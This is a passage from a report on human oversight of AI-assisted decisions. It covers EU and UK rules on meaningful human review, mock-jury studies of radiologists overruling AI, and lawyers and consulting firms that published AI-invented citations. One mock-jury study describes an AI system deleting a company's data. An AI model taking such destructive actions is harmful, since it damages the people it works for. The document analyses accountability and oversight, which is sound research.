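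The ruling closed a gap in which the bank couldn't explain the score behind its decision, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. It also means that adding a person at the end of a process doesn't necessarily make the decision human, because what matters is how much the score determines the outcome. The court did not say how strong that influence must be, so it is arguable whether the ruling covers a lender that usually follows the score but sometimes overrules it.

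### Article 14: building systems that people can oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system.

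The Act's most specific rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other high-risk systems, the organisation using the AI must choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't set how many cases they should review or errors they should catch.

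These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

### The British test: meaningful for each person

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions, with effect from February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation can now let software make many significant decisions alone, but it must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. These safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

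The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a March 2026 report on recruitment, explains that the phrase requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and who has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their hiring tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. The ICO found evidence that the tools were often making the decisions.

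In one of the ICO's examples, software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, although the green candidates may have had a proper human decision from the same manager.

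Unlike the other rules, this test applies to each person's decision separately, and it focuses on the cases reviewers are most likely to skip. The red candidates are like the 28 contracts missing from the auditor's list, since the software has given the reviewer no reason to open them. A firm that measured review by the average time per candidate could easily miss the problem, because the time spent on green candidates would raise the average.

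The ICO also says people who design or configure the software don't count as involved in its decisions, because they do their work before any real candidate applies. The FRC, by contrast, lets audit firms review less if they have tested a tool well. The difference seems reasonable, because an audit firm wants enough evidence about a company's accounts as a whole, whereas a rejected applicant gains nothing from the software being right about other people.

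Employers can either review every candidate properly or accept that the software decides and provide the safeguards for automated decisions. If 1,000 people apply and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing everyone takes 50 hours. If the software decides and 5% of applicants ask for a person to look at the decision, the reviews take two and a half hours. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls the first kind of review human involvement and the second human intervention. Human intervention takes much less time, but it helps only applicants who know their rights and object.

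For police and other law-enforcement bodies, the *Data Protection Act 2018* now also lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A process could therefore come to count as having meaningful human involvement without any change in what its reviewers do.

### What each rule asks of the person

The table compares the main rules and guidance. Some entries come from closely related provisions, such as the AI Act's separate rules on keeping logs.

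| | Must be able to see | Must do | Must have power to change | Must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors using exempt software (FDA) | The basis for the recommendation, including missing patient data | Use their own judgement, though the FDA does not check that they do | The diagnosis or treatment | Nothing specific to the software |
| Lawyers (ABA and SRA) | Enough to understand the tool's limits and check its work | Check as much as the task needs, and every citation in court documents | The advice and anything filed in court | In England, how the firm supervises work and why |
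| Engineers (NSPE and North Carolina) | All the data inputs and the work in progress | Direct the work from the start and, in North Carolina, be able to reproduce it | Both unfinished and final work | In North Carolina, inputs, outputs and checks |
| Overseers of high-risk AI (Article 14) | The system's abilities and limits, and how to interpret its output | Monitor the system and guard against automation bias | Any output, including by stopping the system | Automatic logs, usually kept for at least six months |
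| People deciding about others (UK test) | The individual's information as well as the score | Consider each case before the decision takes effect | The decision about that individual | Enough to show that the involvement was real |

All of these rules let the person reject the AI's output, which is the easiest requirement for an organisation to meet because software almost always has a button for it. The rules differ much more in what the person must do before deciding. Only engineers must be involved before there is anything to review, and only the FDA treats a lack of time as a reason to assume that review won't work.

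Record-keeping is the weakest part of these rules. The AI Act's logs can show what a system produced, but not why a person accepted it. North Carolina's engineers must record how they validated the output, which is more useful. Stakeholders at an ICO roundtable said it was a key challenge to prove that human involvement was more than token. A log of which candidates' answers a manager opened would help, because it could show that she hadn't read some of them, though it couldn't prove that she had read the rest.

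### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan School of Information, thinks that rules like these wrongly assume people can reliably oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people tend to defer to algorithms when they should not, and often make the result worse when they do intervene. Telling them to exercise judgement, or showing them an explanation, does not solve the problem.

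Green's second and more serious objection is that a promise of human oversight can make it acceptable to use a system that nobody should have adopted. For example, a city may want software that predicts which families will neglect their children. If critics point out that the software is inaccurate, the city can reply that a social worker makes the final decision. The software then stays in use, and the social worker can be blamed when it contributes to a terrible mistake.

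He would require a government agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency plans to rely on. The public or its representatives would then be able to review the agency's case and reject it.

Much of the evidence described earlier supports Green. Doctors with training in AI did worse when a model gave them flawed advice, and the ICO's recruiting managers barely looked at the candidates they rejected. But people don't fail at every kind of oversight. In the German breast-screening study, radiologists rejected many of the software's alerts and found cancers by acting on others. Green wants evidence that oversight works, and this study shows that some institutions could provide it.

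Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people can also slow a process down, take responsibility for it or treat the person affected with dignity. A manager who can't tell whether a score is accurate can still listen to an applicant explain a two-year gap in her career. The professors argue that the law should specify which of these jobs the person is there to do. Otherwise an organisation can hire someone who listens well to applicants and claim that this keeps the software's errors under control.

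Johann Laux, in a 2023 paper on the AI Act, accepts that overseers are unreliable and suggests designing institutions with that in mind. An organisation could have several people decide together, require them to give reasons and limit how long they serve, rather than trust one person's diligence. This might work for a few important decisions, such as whether to remove a child from a family, but it would be far too expensive for every job application.

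Green's alternative also has a gap. An agency can show that a system is accurate on average and that the public approves of it, but this doesn't help someone whose circumstances are unlike any the system has processed. That person needs someone with the authority to look at the case again. The British safeguards provide this on request, and they have the further advantage that the employer must admit that software made the decision.

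An employer that wants to claim its managers make the decisions could check this with a test like the one Green suggests. It could add 20 strong, made-up applications to the pile, have the software mark them red, and count how many the managers reject. If they reject 18, the employer has good evidence that the software is deciding about the candidates it marks red, regardless of the instructions in the managers' training manual.

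## Who is blamed when a review misses an error: mock-jury experiments and real cases

Professional rules specify who is responsible for AI-assisted work, but if an error goes unnoticed and somebody sues, a jury may have to decide whether that person was careless. There are few verdicts to learn from because most malpractice claims settle out of court or take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out. Researchers therefore describe invented lawsuits to members of the public and ask them who was at fault.

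### One reading or two

In an experiment reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 adults a case about a suspected stroke. In the case, a radiologist checks a 50-year-old's brain scan for bleeding, because the drug the doctors want to use makes a bleed worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

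About half of the participants read that the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The rest read that the radiologist interpreted it first without the AI, then again with the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the researchers told everyone that the legal standard is the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) thought the radiologist had fallen short of that standard, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading group. The difference is 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

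The mistake, the AI's output and the harm were the same in both versions, so participants were judging how the radiologist had worked. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that participants penalised a doctor who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but that can't be quite right, because this radiologist overruled it. Perhaps a radiologist who dismisses the AI's warning after one look seems careless, while one who had already reached a view seems to have honestly disagreed. Or participants may think two looks are better than one. A third version, in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the warning, would help separate these explanations.

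This result may reassure hospitals more than it should. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times, and as the veterinary radiologists showed, people who decide first may be less willing to reconsider. Jurors might therefore be lenient toward a radiologist for following a procedure that did nothing for the patient. A recorded first reading could also hurt the defence. If the radiologist recorded the bleed at first and then withdrew the finding because the AI had cleared the scan, the patient's lawyer would have proof that the first reading was correct. The experiment did not test that situation, or any other in which the AI also missed the bleed.

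### What the AI found and what jurors knew about it

The same research group had published a larger experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. It used the brain-bleed case with 652 participants and a missed cancer with another 682. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version:

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
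|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists fared worse when the AI had found what they missed. When the AI had missed it too, they fared about as well as with no AI. The 2026 figures fit this pattern. One reading after the flag produced nearly the same result as the 72.9% here, and two readings brought it back close to the level with no AI.

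Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case the effect was smaller and could be due to chance. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", so learning that it errs makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it.

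That sympathy isn't entirely logical. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a flagged scan still has a 50% chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a good reason to look again. The false-alarm rate explains why a radiologist might doubt the flag, but it doesn't excuse a quick look. The experiment also tested only one rate for each kind of error. If only one in 20 alarms were false, disclosing that rate might make jurors harsher.

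Grayson Baird, who led the 2025 study, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". A radiologist can avoid this risk by accepting every flag, but patients would then undergo tests they don't need. In the stroke case, a false alarm could also keep a patient from getting a useful drug.

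Carey describes another way to get an independent first reading. The radiology company vRad runs the AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. If the two disagree, a second radiologist decides whether to send the case back, and the original radiologist decides whether to change the report. A correction helps the patient only if it comes before the treating doctor acts on the report, which in a stroke may be within minutes.

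These experiments show how people assign blame after reading a short written story. The participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors, who might have changed their minds. They also judged only missed abnormalities, not cases in which a radiologist accepted a false alarm and a healthy patient had surgery.

### Cover for agreeing with the AI

A related study, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agreeing with an AI can protect a doctor even when the treatment is the same. Participants considered a case in which chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. The doctor had given either the standard dose or an unusual one, and had either followed or rejected an AI's advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale.

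The 1,202 American participants rated the standard dose at 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor gave it against the AI's advice. They rated the unusual dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when it had not. Whichever dose the doctor chose, ratings were about 0.4 points higher when it matched the AI's recommendation.

German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers also asked 248 German physicians. They too judged the unusual dose more reasonable with the AI's support than without it. For the standard dose, the AI's opinion made no clear difference. So medical training doesn't seem to remove the effect, although it may reduce the AI's influence when the doctor has followed normal practice.

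A half-point difference in reasonableness may not change a verdict, but it gives an unsure doctor who knows that a court may look at the file one more reason to go along with the AI.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

The best-known real cases involve legal citations, which are much easier to check than a brain scan. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister signed the legal grounds for a homeless man's claim against a London council. The council's lawyers tried to look up the cases she cited and found that five did not exist. She said she had taken the citations from her own collection of cases and denied using AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. A judge ordered her and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

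In June 2025 the High Court referred the barrister and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators. It decided not to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because she was so junior. It also questioned whether those responsible for her training had supervised her properly and given her suitable work.

The same judgment covered a second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which a solicitor was responsible for documents that cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. He had relied on legal research by his own client, who had used AI. The solicitor should have checked that research but did not, even though clients normally pay lawyers to get the law right. The court referred him to his regulator as well.

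Neither lawyer needed to understand how a language model works to find these errors. They only had to look up each case.

### Consultants who cited invented sources

The Australian government's employment department hired Deloitte's Australian firm to independently check a system that helps penalise people on benefits who miss their obligations. According to Paoli (2025), the firm's $290,000 report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney spotted the errors. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, and taxpayers paid the rest. eMarketer's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms* adds that a revised version disclosed the use of an OpenAI model.

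Three more of the world's biggest accounting networks had similar embarrassments in 2026. The reports were marketing and research publications, so they had a firm's reputation behind them but not the formal sign-off that an audit opinion requires.

KPMG published a report on AI agents in October 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and the UK's National Health Service complained to the Financial Times that the report misdescribed how they used AI. KPMG withdrew it after about eight months and began an investigation. Only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

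In May 2026 EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty schemes. AB magazine reports that one investigation found up to 60% of the report's references were invented. Its figures were also inconsistent. The summary valued all loyalty points at more than $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused, but a later page valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

Four reports from PwC's Middle East firm drew similar criticism in July. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes a footnote that cited a news article for a survey the article never mentioned. Another link contained a tag showing that it had come from ChatGPT. According to ThePrint, the reports dated from 2024 to 2026, so some had been public for more than a year.

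The firms' readers bore most of the harm. Someone who used KPMG's account of the health service's AI systems to plan their own systems had no fee to reclaim, and may never have heard that KPMG withdrew the account.

Checking a few citations would have caught most of this. If 40 of 45 citations are faulty, a reviewer who opens one at random has an 89% chance of finding a problem, and opening two raises that to 99%. If 60% are faulty, opening three gives a 94% chance. Checking all 45 at two minutes each would take an hour and a half. Nancy Hom, an internal auditor, lists opening every source herself as one of three simple checks (Hom 2026, in *AI Output*). The invented descriptions of UBS and the other organisations would have taken longer to check, but emailing each one might have been enough.

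These cases are a biased sample of what reviewers miss. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the problems at KPMG and PwC, and it has a commercial interest in finding such errors. The Financial Times verified the PwC findings, so there is little reason to doubt those. A bigger source of bias is that outsiders can look up a footnote but can't see a client's contracts, so they will catch invented sources much more often than a missing warehouse lease. The public record therefore probably overrepresents reviewers who skipped an easy check, compared with those who faced a hard one.

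### Powerless or careless?

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people can be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complicated automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also known about problems with the pipes for weeks and kept the reactor running.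 Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that blame only them.

People can also be blamed for failures that were only partly within their control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. *Unsafe at any AUC* treats the safety driver as a moral crumple zone, because prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that predictably sets in when a car nearly always drives itself. The driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against the company.

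People seem inclined to blame the human even without evidence of carelessness. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked people about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, without showing which member was at fault. In their largest test of a discrimination case, 601 participants rated an employee's responsibility at 64 out of 100 on average if the teammate was an AI and 55 if it was another person. When they imagined being the employee, the scores were 56 and 45. Participants apparently saw the AI as less free to act differently. The studies used imagined situations and were not preregistered, but all four found the same effect.

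Limiting a person's options may not shift the blame to the technology's makers. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one possible responses. Those with one option held the AI and its developer no more responsible than those with six did.

The lawyers in the real cases could have caught the errors. They had access to the law reports, the skill to use them and the right to delete a citation, and nothing suggests they lacked the time to look up a few cases. The consultants could also have checked the sources in their own footnotes. Calling either group moral crumple zones would excuse them for skipping a check that a careful student would make.

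The signatory's employer can also be responsible. If a junior consultant had one afternoon to finish a report and no one asked to see the sources, the firm made the failure likely. The High Court followed the same reasoning when it raised questions about the barrister's training. The signatory is still partly to blame when a supervisor has also failed.

Other reviewers in earlier sections fit Elish's idea better. The audit partner whose tool missed the "uplift" contract had no signal that anything was wrong, and a central team had written the prompts. If her firm had also refused to let her sample the unselected contracts, blaming her alone would repeat the mistake of the Three Mile Island headlines. Cigna's doctors fall in between. They could presumably have opened a file, but their employer built a process that let them deny 50 claims in ten seconds.

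A useful test is whether a competent person with the same time and material as the reviewer would probably have found the error and been able to stop it. The radiologist in the mock trials clearly could have stopped the error once it was found. But the participants had no expert witnesses to help them judge whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed.

### Does a named signatory make firms pay for review?

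There is a good case for having one person sign the result, even when many people contributed. If a vendor, a project team and a committee share responsibility, each can assume somebody else checked the footnotes. A named signatory has a personal reason to ask for time to check them, and can refuse to sign. Refusal is expensive for a firm with a deadline, so the signatory has some bargaining power over the budget.

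The comparison with the consulting reports offers weak support. The same firms also run audit practices, in which a partner signs the audit report and a regulator can inspect the file. No similar scandal over invented evidence has emerged from their audits, but auditors' working papers are private, so outsiders would have trouble discovering invented evidence.

The argument works only if the penalty also reaches whoever controls the budget. Suppose that checking a report's sources costs a firm $300, and that an unchecked report has a 1% chance of causing a public scandal. If the scandal would cost the firm $50,000, the expected loss is $500 and the check is worth buying. If the firm can limit its loss to $10,000 by blaming and dismissing the author, the expected loss is only $100, less than the price of the check. A firm that can easily replace the person who signs its reports may therefore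 have less reason to pay for review.

The threat of blame may not change how people check. In Liu and Wu's trial, physicians were no more accurate when told they were fully responsible. Requiring a signature is more likely to help before the review starts, when the signatory can still negotiate for more time, than once she is looking at the draft.

### How the bill is divided

A court can't order an AI to pay compensation, so any blame jurors want to put on it has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives that blame. Their 199 mock jurors each read two stories about harm involving generative AI, such as one in which an AI system deletes a company's data. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an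 AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

About 36% of participants had blamed the AI in at least one story. In one case, three of them initially assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's entire share to the company. Another divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

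In 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault, at least part of that fault shifted to the user or the victim. This count includes judgements where everyone else's share simply rose in proportion, but in 26 cases the user or the victim received more than a proportional share. A professional who prompts a firm's AI tool and signs the result would be the "user" in these stories, although none of them was about a professional review.

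How much each party then pays depends on the liability rule. Suppose a client loses $1 million because of a faulty AI-assisted analysis, and a court finds the professional firm 60% at fault and the software vendor 40%. Under proportionate liability, the firm owes $600,000 and the client must pursue the vendor for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the full $1 million from the firm, which then has to recover $400,000 from the vendor.

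If the firm's contract with the vendor limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $50,000, the firm ends up paying $950,000 for an error that was 40% the vendor's fault. *Unsafe at any AUC* counts such disclaimers among the ways AI providers push responsibility onto users. A firm has a better chance of changing these terms before it buys the tool, when it can ask for a higher limit, for the vendor to cover certain kinds of failure, and for access to the logs it would need to prove what happened. Nguyen and colleagues expect companies that develop and deploy AI to settle their shares of liability by contract, since both can usually afford lawyers. A small law firm buying a standard subscription may not be able to negotiate its terms.

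American states differ on when joint and several liability applies, and many impose it only on defendants whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues propose applying it to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims lose less when jurors misplace the blame. That would help an injured client, but it could leave a careless small firm paying for a large vendor's mistakes.

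An employee who signs usually doesn't pay the client, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for having to pay all the damages. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, they would likewise add its share of the fault to that of the firm that deployed it. They have no settled rule for this yet.

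Legislators have started to write liability rules for AI. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault for unlawful discrimination between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. In the EU, makers of AI products released from December 9, 2026 will be liable for harm caused by defects, even if no one proves negligence. But the EU rules cover people who suffer injury, property damage or lost data, so they would not help a company that lost money through a bad audit.

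Professionals disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take responsibility, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

Contracts and insurance can settle who pays the compensation, but a professional can't transfer her licence or her duties to a vendor. The barrister in *Ayinde* would have had to face her regulator even if someone else had paid the £2,000.
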